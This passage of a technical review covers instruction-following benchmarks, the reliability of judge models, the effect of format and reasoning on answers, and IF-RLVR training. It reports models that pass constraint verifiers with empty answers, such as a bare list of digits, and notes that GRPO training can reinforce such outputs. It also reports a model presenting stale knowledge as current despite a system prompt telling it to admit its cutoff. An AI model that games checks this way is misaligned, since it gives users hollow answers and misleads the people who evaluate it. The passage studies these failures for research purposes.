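| 4. Is the reply under 40 words? | 2 | Yes | 0 |
| 5. Is the reply polite? | 2 | Yes | 0 |

A plain average gives 3 of 5, or 60%. With dependencies, the score is 1 of 5, or 20%. The lower figure seems a better measure of the response, since the shop would refund a working kettle. But the penalty for one mistake depends on its position. If the model had followed every step and written a polite reply of 45 words, it would have lost only question 4 and scored 80%.

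A model can also succeed on a conditional instruction by luck if the correct branch tends to be in the same position. Wen and colleagues found this bias in the instructions their annotators wrote, so they rewrote the conditions to make the correct branch equally likely in each position.

ComplexBench also directly scores whether a response completes the basic task, regardless of the other constraints. This is one of its most common questions, labeled "helpfulness".

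### AdvancedIF and ComplexIF

Newer tests have longer checklists. AdvancedIF, which Yun He and colleagues presented at ACL in 2026, has 1,645 prompts with rubrics written by experts. *LIFT* reports an average of between six and ten criteria per prompt. Some prompts are single complex requests, some are conversations in which earlier constraints still apply, and others include a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's first message. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) reused much of AdvancedIF in *RubricEval*, a study of judge models, and counted an average of 9.8 criteria for those with system prompts and 6.1 for conversations.

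Experts are expensive, so *ComplexIF*, from November 2026, generates its tasks automatically. A language model removes the constraints from existing requests, and the pipeline builds new conversations around the remaining topics. For the half, or split, that is checked by programs, it places one to three IFBench constraints at different points in a conversation of four to ten user turns. For the rubric split, Claude Opus 4.6 writes new tasks and criteria modelled on those in AdvancedIF. A strong model then gets up to eight attempts at each task, and the researchers keep the task only if at least one attempt meets every constraint. Every task was therefore solvable when they built the test.

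The 14 models in the comparison write only the last response of each conversation, and that response passes only if it meets all the constraints. Rubric scores are averages over three judge models.

| | Program-checked split | Rubric split |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,245 | 1,471 |
| Constraints per task | 1 to 3 | 1 to 20 (median 6) |
| Highest pass rate | 48.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
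| Lowest pass rate | 11.9% (Qwen3 32B) | 53.0% (Qwen3.5 4B) |
| Individual constraints met, all models | 37.5% | 90.6% |

Models met rubric criteria more than twice as often as IFBench constraints. The criteria cover common requests, such as staying in a role, whereas an IFBench constraint might require a keyword at an exact word position. Lenient scoring by the judge models may account for part of the gap.

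The two splits rank the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but different models lead. Claude Opus 4.6 had two advantages on the rubric split. The tasks were selected using its attempts, so it had solved each one at least once, and it was also one of the three judges. It led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.0 points when it was the judge and by 1.6 when GPT-5.5 was. Comparisons between proprietary and open models also need care, because the proprietary models reasoned before answering and most of the open ones did not. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% on the program-checked split.

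The average pass rate on the program-checked split fell from 33.4% for tasks with one constraint to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The share of individual constraints met stayed between 33% and 40%, so the extra constraints gave models more chances to fail a task without making each constraint noticeably harder to meet. Conversation length made no measurable difference, and models met constraints from the first turn as often as recent ones.

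### LIFT-Bench and constraint density

In most tests, each constraint applies to the whole response. LIFT-Bench, which *LIFT* introduced in October 2026, attaches constraints to single sections of a document. Its 784 tasks each ask for a document on a given topic, and most supply an outline. In one task, on the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section has to discuss the event's importance and its origins, contain the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. A judge model assesses the first two constraints, and programs check the others. Both checks use only that section's text.

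Constraint density is the number of constraints on one section. The researchers can vary it while keeping the topics and outlines the same, because they generate a pool of possible constraints for each document and sample more or fewer of them. A task can have up to 80 constraints in total. The score for a task with an outline is

score = 0.1 × share of outline checks passed + 0.9 × share of other constraints met

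*LIFT* claims that a response that met every formatting constraint without forming a meaningful document would score close to zero. This is true of a response that only copies the outline, but not of every such response, because the 90% covers program-checked constraints as well as judged ones. If every section had the same four constraints as the one on hockey history, a response with the right headings, a few words of German and "tournament" three times in each section could score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 with none of the required content. A complete article in English that used "tournament" twice per section would also score 0.55. Requiring content keeps an empty document from getting full marks, but it doesn't guarantee that a useful document will score higher.

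The researchers tested 17 models, with eight responses per task. In "structured" tasks, the constraints apply to sections of an outline. In "flat" tasks, there is no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole response. These are the average scores of the nine models in the main comparison:

| Model | Structured | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
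| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strongest models score about 0.95 on structured tasks, but no model exceeds 0.85 on either set of flat tasks. GPT-5.5 also falls from first to fifth in the ranking, Qwen3.8 rises from seventh to third, and the small GPT-5 nano matches GPT-5.5.

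Flat tasks have far fewer constraints, so the number of constraints can't explain the drop. When the researchers compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, every model but Qwen3.8 still scored significantly lower on the flat ones. One possible reason is that a rule such as "write in uppercase" is easier to break somewhere in a whole document than in one section. Another is that some flat tasks may contain clashing constraints. The pipeline avoids certain conflicts within each type of constraint but doesn't check a task's constraints against one another. A low score on flat tasks could therefore reflect faulty prompts as well as a weak model.

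Higher density hurts weak models most. On short documents, GPT-5 nano fell from 0.71 at the lowest density to 0.47 at the highest, while GPT-5.5 fell from 0.97 to 0.93. Constraints scored by a judge model reduced GPT-5 nano's scores more than constraints checked by a program did.

A section's score also depends on constraints elsewhere in the document. Among sections with the same number of constraints, scores fell by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3 with each step up in the density of constraints in the rest of the document. In ComplexIF, by contrast, the share of individual constraints met stayed flat, but its program-checked tasks have at most three constraints each.

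### How accurate the judges are

These scores depend on the judge, and judges make many mistakes. To test LIFT-Bench's judge, Gemma-4-31B, the researchers asked people to label 305 pairs of a constraint and a response. The people decided that the response met the constraint in 227 pairs and failed it in 78. The judge then assessed the same pairs in two ways:

| What the judge saw | Good responses accepted | Bad responses accepted | Macro-F1 |
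|---|---|---|---|
| The full prompt and full response | 224 of 227 | 68 of 78 | 0.54 |
| Only the relevant text, with a short request for it | 221 of 227 | 45 of 78 | 0.73 |

F1 penalizes both missing members of a class and wrongly including others. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for good responses (0.90 in the second row) and for bad ones (0.56). A judge that accepted everything would get a macro-F1 of 0.43. Showing the judge only the relevant text helped more than switching to a better judge model, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the right passage.

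LIFT-Bench uses the narrower view, but even then its judge accepted 45 of the 78 bad responses, or 58%. It accepted 97% of the good ones. If those rates held across the benchmark, a model that truly met a share p of the judged constraints would appear to meet

0.97 × p + 0.58 × (1 − p)

A model that met 90% of them would appear to meet 93%, and one that met 50% would appear to meet 78%, so a real gap of 40 points would shrink to about 16. The rates may well differ in practice, because the researchers selected the 305 pairs partly by an earlier judge's verdicts, so the sample isn't typical. Still, a judge that accepts so many bad responses will inflate the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones.

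*ComplexIF* compared judge models with each other instead of with people. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B graded the same responses from all 14 models. The average pass rates they gave were 68.1%, 61.2% and 64.3%, respectively. Each model's score varied by 5.0 to 8.7 points depending on the judge, which is more than the 1.8 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 on the three-judge average. The judges still ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97.

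The judges agreed less on individual criteria than their raw agreement rates suggest. The closest pair, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, gave the same verdict on 94.5% of judged criteria. But each judge passes about 90% of criteria, so two judges would agree about 85% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 for this pair and as low as 0.53 for the others. Errors in individual verdicts can average out over thousands of criteria, which would explain the stable rankings, but they matter more when someone relies on a single verdict. This comparison cannot detect mistakes that all three judges share.

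Pan and colleagues looked at criteria that judges find difficult. They gave four strong models the full checklist for each response and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The four models then reconsidered each remaining criterion separately, and the 2,034 on which they now agreed became the easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four models' arguments about the criteria still in dispute. The 1,452 criteria on which these two agreed became the hard set.

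The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the response met and its accuracy on criteria the response failed. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o, a common judge in instruction-following tests, scored 84.4% on the easy set but only 56.0% on the hard one. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 scored 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it had helped decide the correct answers. Those answers are also uncertain, because people who labelled a sample of 160 criteria agreed with 85% of the answers. The easiest criteria had already been removed, so the results are weak evidence of how often judges err on an ordinary checklist.

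Judge scores depend on the grading procedure as well as the judge model. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 70.4% when it answered a whole checklist at once, with reasoning, and 82.2% when it graded each criterion in a separate call. Pan and colleagues also had three judges grade the same Qwen2.5-7B responses to CFBench prompts. With the whole checklist at once and no reasoning, the constraint scores ranged from 55% under GPT-5.1 to 80% under GPT-4o. With separate calls and reasoning, they ranged from 62% to 74%. Separate calls are slower and cost more. ComplexIF's judges grade all of a task's judged criteria in one call, so the gaps between them might be smaller with separate calls.

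*IF-CRITIC* (2026) describes a judge model trained to assess constraints one by one from a checklist, and reports that it outperforms general models such as o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro as a judge. But even a better judge needs a good checklist, and *RubricBench* (2026) found that rubrics written by models were considerably worse than rubrics written by experts. This is a concern for the newest tests, since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote LIFT-Bench's content criteria and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ComplexIF's.

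### What programs and judges get wrong

Programs count more reliably than judge models, which often make mistakes. In RubricEval, GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of the criteria about ordering and 68.7% of those that set a quantity. In early trials for ComplexBench, Wen and colleagues found that judge models handled open-ended questions well but were poor at checking lengths and keywords, so ComplexBench combines judge models and programs. For the kettle reply, a language model would first pick out the reply from the rest of the response, and a program would then count its words. The count will be correct only if the model picks out the right text.

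Automated checks can also be too literal. One ComplexIF task asks for a poem in which the last word of each sentence becomes the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so it failed the whole task. Some IFBench checkers are also faulty. One that checks for nested bullet points rejects any response with an asterisk elsewhere, such as in bold text, so *ComplexIF* leaves that constraint out. An update to IFBench's code also caused the reference responses to three ComplexIF tasks to fail.

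Judge models can assess instructions that no program could. In another ComplexIF task, the system prompt tells the model that its knowledge of social media ends in early 2023 and that it should admit this if asked about later trends. Four turns in, after receiving several drafts of posts, the user asks which hashtags are popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered with what it called the latest advice. Two of the judges caught the failure, even though the response had the right tone and included the hashtags and emoji that the rubric also required.

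A judge model can apply a criterion correctly and still miss problems the criterion doesn't cover. For example, LIFT-Bench's criterion on hockey history requires the section to trace the championships back to the first official tournament. A section that gives the wrong date could still pass, because the judge has no reference text to check the facts against. Under many checklists, a clear explanation would also get the same score as a clumsy one that mentions the same points.

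## Experiments on prompts: what added constraints do to the answer

Yoon and colleagues tested what a constraint does to an answer by giving models each request in IFBench twice, once with the constraint and once without it. The three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated both answers. All the frontier models in the comparison answered the plain requests well. Adding the constraint lowered the quality of every model's answers, and the largest drops were among the models that satisfied the most constraints.

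Ranking models by constraint satisfaction would therefore tend to favour those whose answers lose the most quality. Whether that loss counts against the models depends on how much of it they could have avoided.

### Forced and avoidable losses

DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which scored 7.33 points lower than its unconstrained answer. Almost all of that loss was avoidable, because a writer could work five dates or quantities into a full explanation and leave out any other numbers.

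Other constraints unavoidably lower the score. The judges rate each response as an answer to the request, and their instructions mention depth and creativity. If a user wants photosynthesis explained in ten words, even the best ten-word answer will lose marks for depth, although the user didn't want depth. The copy constraints in IFBench have a larger effect. They tell the model to ignore the request, so a model that obeys should score close to the minimum.

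Forced losses could also explain why the most obedient models lose most. Suppose every unconstrained answer scores 9, the best answer that meets the constraint scores 7, and an answer that ignores the constraint still scores 9. Here are two invented models that always write the best answer open to them:

| Model | Constraints met | Average quality | Fall from 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.4 | 1.6 |
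| B | 50% | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.0 | 1.0 |

Model A loses more quality only because it follows the constraints more often. The pattern across models is therefore weak evidence of empty answers. The DeepSeek response is better evidence, but it is a single case.

Separating the two kinds of loss takes a third answer to each prompt, the best one that passes the verifier:

total loss = (unconstrained answer − best passing answer) + (best passing answer − model's answer)

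The first bracket is the forced loss and the second is the avoidable loss. Researchers can't be sure they have found the best passing answer, but they could take the best of many attempts by several models, or ask a person to write one. If they missed a better answer, the true forced loss is smaller than their estimate. An easier check is to compare two models only on prompts where both pass. If one explains the topic and the other lists five digits, the constraint can't be the reason for the difference.

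Yoon and colleagues' comparison of frontier models has no such third answer. They do print pairs of passing answers from differently trained versions of smaller models, with quality scores out of 10:

| Request | Constraint | Empty answer | Fuller answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads | Mark list items with "!?!?" | The four terms alone: 1 | A short definition of each: 6 |
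| Explain a Python function | Use no word more than five times | "config": 1 | Three sentences: 7 |

The empty answers could have scored at least five or six points more and still passed. These are also chosen examples, so they don't show how much of the average loss is avoidable.

### Format restrictions and reasoning

Maths problems avoid the difficulty of judging a shortened answer, because their answers are either right or wrong. If a model solves a problem in plain text but gets it wrong when asked for JSON, a format of labelled fields that other software can read, the format didn't force the error, because a JSON field can hold the same reasoning as plain text.

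Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested this on models of the time. These are average scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, over several wordings of the prompt:

| Model | Plain text | JSON, fields not specified | JSON, fields specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.33 | 89.66 | 89.21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.51 | 86.99 | 23.44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.99 | 74.70 | 49.25 |
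| Llama 3 8B | 75.13 | 64.67 | 48.90 |

Asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly, except for Llama, but specifying the fields lowered them sharply for three of the four models. Parsing errors may explain part of Claude's large drop, since they occurred in 60% of its JSON responses to these problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost no such errors, but its score still fell by more than 25 points.

On another task, joining the last letters of several names, Tam and colleagues traced the harm from format restrictions to the order of the fields. In JSON mode, a setting that makes the output valid JSON, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response put the answer field before the reasoning field. A model writes from left to right, so the reasoning came too late to help. Format restrictions did less harm in classification, where they narrow the choice of answers. JSON mode made Gemini 1.5 Flash considerably better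 at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses.

In *Say What You Mean* (November 2024), Kurt attributed the poor JSON results to the prompts. One of them told Llama 3 8B "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. With clearer prompts and an example, the model scored slightly higher with an enforced structure than without one on all three reasoning tasks, including GSM8K (78% versus 77%) and the last-letter task (77% versus 73%). Kurt wrote for .txt, a company that specialises in structured output and so has an interest in the result.

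An independent rerun, Dylan Castillo's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), supported the reply for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. On a task of tracking objects through a series of swaps, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% in plain text and 89.8% with an enforced JSON schema, which specifies the fields. With three worked examples in the prompt, the gap widened, and the scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. The two formats scored about the same on the other two tasks. Poor prompts evidently caused much of the original effect, but not all of it.

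### Whether the prompt or the decoder does the damage

A required format can interfere with the answer through the instruction in the prompt and through constrained decoding, which the software running the model may use to block any token that would break the format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately by testing ten models on maths, science, logic and writing, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

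For the six open-weight models, asking for the format lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Accuracy was 61.5% for free text, 57.3% when the format was requested but not enforced, and 55.7% when it was enforced. Enforcement raised the share of validly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not increase the share of correct answers.

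One model, GPT-5.4 nano, did much worse under enforcement. It solved 88.9% of the maths problems in free text but only 29.5% on one prompt with enforced XML, where it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." As with DeepSeek's five digits, the output was valid but contained no answer. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% on the same prompt. Lee and colleagues suggest that the newer model's training in structured output had concentrated on JSON.

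Without enforcement, GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with a format than without one, by 1.2 to 2.5 points on average, so structured output does not inherently cause the loss.

The writing tests are closer to the open-ended requests in IFBench. A judge model rated the prose, and asking for LaTeX, a typesetting language, lowered GPT-5 nano's quality score from 61.7% to 56.9% and Qwen3-8B's from 51.5% to 37.8%. To check whether the markup itself had lowered the ratings, Lee and colleagues removed it and had the text rated again, but most of the loss remained.

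Lee and colleagues also let the models answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format in a second step. On the reasoning tasks, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with the one-step method and worsened it in two. In the writing test, it cut GPT-5 nano's loss from 4.8 points to 1.5. These results show that the same model could meet the constraint and give a better answer, a comparison the IFBench experiment lacks. Researchers could test the five-number constraint the same way, by having the model explain first and then edit the explanation to meet the constraint.

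A newer study, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026), disagrees about where the damage occurs. It tested three models and found that asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. It attributes most of the harm to enforcement, which lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. With so few models tested, both results may be right, and GPT-5.4 nano's collapse under XML shows how much the effect of enforcement can vary between models.

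### The number of constraints

The results from ComplexIF and LIFT-Bench show how well models meet constraints as more are added, but not how the added constraints affect the answer to the request.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, comes closer by keeping 100 hard maths problems fixed and making the JSON schema more demanding. The smallest schema has only an answer field. The next adds a field for reasoning, the next asks for structured steps, and the full schema also wants the known values, the approach and a verification of each step. These are the percentages of correct answers:

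| Model | No JSON | Answer only | Reasoning field | Structured steps | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

Once the schema has a reasoning field, each added constraint lowers accuracy. But GPT-4o did worst with the smallest schema, which had no room for reasoning, and adding one field raised its accuracy by more than 40 points.

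The full schema also makes the prompt much longer, so Fan wrote a control prompt to request the same content in ordinary prose. In a separate set of runs, Haiku scored 88.7% with a short prompt, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with the full JSON schema. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3%, 53.7% and 34.3%. The extra demands on content lowered each model's score by eight or nine points, and putting that content into JSON lowered it by about another 28 points for Haiku and 19 for GPT-4o-mini.

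Haiku's large drop came mostly from the 2,048-token limit on response length, which 49% of its JSON responses hit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0%, less than five points below its score without JSON. This also helps explain why Lee and colleagues, who used simpler schemas, found no loss for the same model. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and a longer one barely improved its score.

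Fan concludes that a format harms models with little spare capacity but not strong models. The evidence for strong models is less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the full schema in the original experiment but 60% and 63% in later reruns, while its other scores held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the service that runs the model. This is possible, but the drop still casts doubt on the main example of an unaffected model. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a net difference of seven problems out of 133, which could be due to chance.

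The fields of a schema are also related to each other, unlike a word limit, a required phrase and a ban on commas, so Fan's results may not apply to a list of unrelated constraints.

### Thinking before answering

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that models often become worse at meeting a prompt's constraints when they write out their reasoning first. The study evaluated 15 models and compared direct answers with answers to prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, 13 of the 14 models in the comparison scored lower on IFEval, and all of them scored lower on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B had one of the larger drops on IFEval, from 75.2% to 59.0%.

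Li and colleagues read the responses that reasoning had changed. Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual word requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed a simple rule, or added a helpful comment that broke one. They also found that models placed less attention on the words stating the constraint when reasoning came first. Attention is the weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it writes the next one. Some decline is expected, because the reasoning adds many tokens that share that weight.

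When reasoning lowered a model's score, asking the model to review its draft sometimes raised the score above its original level. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.6% with neither reasoning nor review, 57.7% with reasoning, and 74.3% when a review followed the reasoning. On ComplexBench, however, the review lowered most models' scores.

Prompted reasoning changes the wording of the prompt as well as the way the model answers. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoided this by using models with a thinking mode that can be switched on or off, and gave the same model the same IFEval prompts both ways. Only the final answer went to the verifier. Accuracy here is strict and prompt-level:

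| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | −2.40 | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | −0.55 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | −2.22 | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37 | 64.70 | +3.33 | 12.6% | 9.1% |

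The average changes are much smaller than many of those from prompted reasoning, but they understate how many individual results changed. For the Qwen3 models, between 10% and 20% of prompts changed outcome. Some of this may be the general fragility that IFEval++ measures. Three of the four Hunyuan models, made by Tencent, improved with thinking, and the fourth stayed level.

Thinking helped models follow what Senthil Kumar calls planning constraints, which involve the whole response, such as word counts and letter frequencies. It made them worse at following precision constraints, which a single wrong token can break, such as using no commas or ending on an exact phrase. Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the difference between them in Qwen3 partly results from how they were chosen. The Hunyuan results are a fairer test. All four models improved on the planning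 group, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and declined on the precision group, by 5.3 to 9.6 points.

Much of the harm comes from longer answers, which give a model more chances to use a comma. For Qwen3, precision fell by 8.5 points overall but by only about two points among pairs of answers of similar length. The second figure excludes the prompts where thinking changed the length most, so it may understate the effect.

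Senthil Kumar also copied internal activations from a passing run into the failing run, changing only how the model had processed the prompt. With thinking on, 52% of the precision failures could be repaired by at least one such change, but with thinking off, only 31% of the planning failures could. The benefit of thinking for planning seems to depend more on the reasoning the model writes out.

Results for newer models are also mixed. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests exact operations on characters, found that thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at a palindrome task and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on character-level tasks. Switching thinking mode off may not stop a model from reasoning in its visible answer, so *Thinking Inertia* (2026) compares the switch alone with stronger measures. The strictest begins the model's response with "The answer is" so that it has to answer at once.

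IFEval doesn't measure whether thinking improves the content of an answer, but Lee and colleagues' tests do. In those tests, thinking significantly raised the accuracy of formatted answers in 43 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 11, but it did not close the gap in writing quality. With thinking, a model might therefore give a better answer and still fail an IFEval check because of a stray comma.

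### Constraints on the reasoning itself

Users may also want to control the reasoning, for example to keep it short or to read it in their own language. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight reasoning models on 300 maths and science questions. Each question came with one constraint on the reasoning: a language, a word limit, a closing disclaimer, JSON, capital letters or no commas. For comparison, they asked the models to write their reasoning in the main response under the same constraint.

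The models followed the constraints 57.3% of the time in the main response but only 15.6% in the separate reasoning that comes before it. Qwen3-235B, which followed constraints best in the main response, dropped from 78.7% there to 25.0% in its reasoning. No model produced its reasoning in JSON or in capitals, although GPT-OSS-120B managed JSON 75% of the time in the main response. The models clearly understood the constraints and could meet them elsewhere. Kwon and colleagues suggest that training causes this gap, because it rewards correct final answers and puts little weight on the form of the reasoning.

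Telling a model that its reasoning had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by about 17 points on average. Part of that gain came from the word limit, which models meet more easily on a second attempt because they often reason more briefly.

Kwon and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of reasoning that obeyed the constraints. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With more training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. They attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting, since the training examples came from a different source than the test questions. The experiment had no control model trained on the same examples without the constraints, so it can't rule out that the constraints themselves made the reasoning less useful.

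## Training runs that reward only constraint checks

The experiments on prompts do not show what happens when a model is trained to pass the checks. The clearest evidence comes from training runs that reward nothing else. Pyatkin and colleagues established this approach with a method they call IF-RLVR, and later teams repeated it on other models and measured more of its side effects.

### How IF-RLVR works

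The method repeats five steps:

1. Pick a request at random from the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data.
2. Append between one and six constraints. These come from 54 types: the 25 in IFEval and 29 new ones, called IFTrain, that don't overlap with IFBench. A list of known conflicts keeps incompatible constraints apart.
3. Have the model write 16 responses to the prompt.
4. Run every verifier on every response and add up the results.
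5. Update the model with GRPO, using these totals as the rewards.

For most experiments, the researchers built 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and 2,000 training steps took about a day on eight GPUs. As in the photosynthesis example, no part of the process checks whether a response answers the request.

### Which training prompts helped

Models trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints did better on both tests than models trained on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. One possible reason is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all receive the same reward. If a model meets a constraint 90% of the time, all 16 responses to a one-constraint prompt will pass about 19% of the time, and the prompt then contributes nothing to training. With six constraints, all 16 responses are very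 unlikely to receive the same reward.

Training on more types of constraint also helped, mainly on the test that used those types. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on all 29 IFTrain types plus between five and 25 types from IFEval. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on the number of IFEval types.

Widening the range of numbers used in the constraints often helped as well. Models trained on a range that extended beyond IFEval's scored about the same on IFEval as models trained on its exact range, or better.

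The researchers also left out one category of constraint at a time during training. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while removing letter-case or format constraints barely changed it. The small effect of removing letter-case or format constraints is weak evidence that skills transfer between categories, because the model had less to learn in those two. Before any of this training, it already met 94.2% of format constraints and 82.9% of letter-case constraints, compared with 68.6% of length constraints.

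### GRPO against DPO

To compare GRPO with DPO on verifier-chosen pairs, Pyatkin and colleagues trained two versions of Tülu 3 8B with each method, on the same prompts and constraints. These are strict scores:

| Starting model | Method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| After SFT | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| After SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| After SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

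GRPO scores nine or ten points higher than DPO on IFEval. On the unfamiliar constraints of IFBench, its lead is 3.4 points from one starting model and 1.3 from the other, and 1.3 points is about four prompts out of 300. The final IF-RLVR model scored 44.6 on IFBench, so other differences between the runs, possibly including how strictly they were scored, affected IFBench results more than the choice between GRPO and DPO.

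Each DPO pair needs a response that meets every constraint, and such responses are scarce. The researchers collected responses from five existing models. The best of them, Qwen-72B, met every constraint on 26% of prompts, and Llama 3 8B did so on 6%. Among the fully correct responses, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and only 2% to prompts with five, so the pairs come mostly from easy prompts. GRPO needs no pairs, so outside this comparison it can also train on the hard prompts.

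Two other teams got less from DPO. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 72.64 on IFEval. DPO lowered the score to 71.53, and eight rounds of DPO on fresh responses ended at the original 72.64. Only about a fifth of the instructions produced both a passing and a failing response. GRPO reached 83.73, though with an extra check that the response fulfilled the user's intent. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for a company's internal applications, where most prompts are in Russian. In trials on Qwen3-8B, DPO did not improve instruction following and made responses about 1.5 times as long.

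GRPO had the opposite effect on length from DPO when Tsymboi and colleagues rewarded only constraint checks. The reward rose and the responses became much shorter. The difference probably comes from where each method gets its examples. Ordinary models rarely write empty answers, so few DPO pairs contain one. GRPO keeps sampling from the model during training, and once an empty answer passes the checks, the next update makes empty answers more likely.

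### Starting from a base model

A base model is one that has been through pretraining but not fine-tuning. Pyatkin and colleagues ran IF-RLVR on three base models and on fine-tuned models from the same families:

| Family | Start | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 88.2 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 3 DPO | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Base | 87.8 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instruct | 89.1 | 45.9 |
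| OLMo 2 | Base | 70.4 | 46.6 |
| OLMo 2 | Instruct | 74.5 | 44.6 |

The base models finish lower on IFEval but higher on IFBench, where they lead by eight to ten points in two families and by two in the third. The starting point may not be the cause, because the base models also used a prompt template that asks for reasoning first, had a limit of 10,240 tokens instead of 2,048, and trained without a KL penalty. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the combination of IF-RLVR with reasoning.

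Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did about as well as the base models on IFBench when its training mixed ordinary prompts with prompts that contain a finished answer, followed by a request to rewrite it to meet a constraint. This mix raised its score from 45.9 to 54.8.

The IFBench lead is also weak evidence of usefulness. The Qwen2.5 model trained from the base passed more than half of IFBench but scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended requests in which a judge model compares each response with a reference model's. It lost almost every comparison. The model had never been fine-tuned as an assistant, so the low score isn't evidence that IF-RLVR made its responses worse.

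### The cost to other abilities

Tülu 3 8B gives a fairer before-and-after comparison, because it was already a working assistant:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After DPO and IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 20.7 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, school maths | 76.2 | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.9 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
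| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 69.7 | 68.7 | 68.9 |

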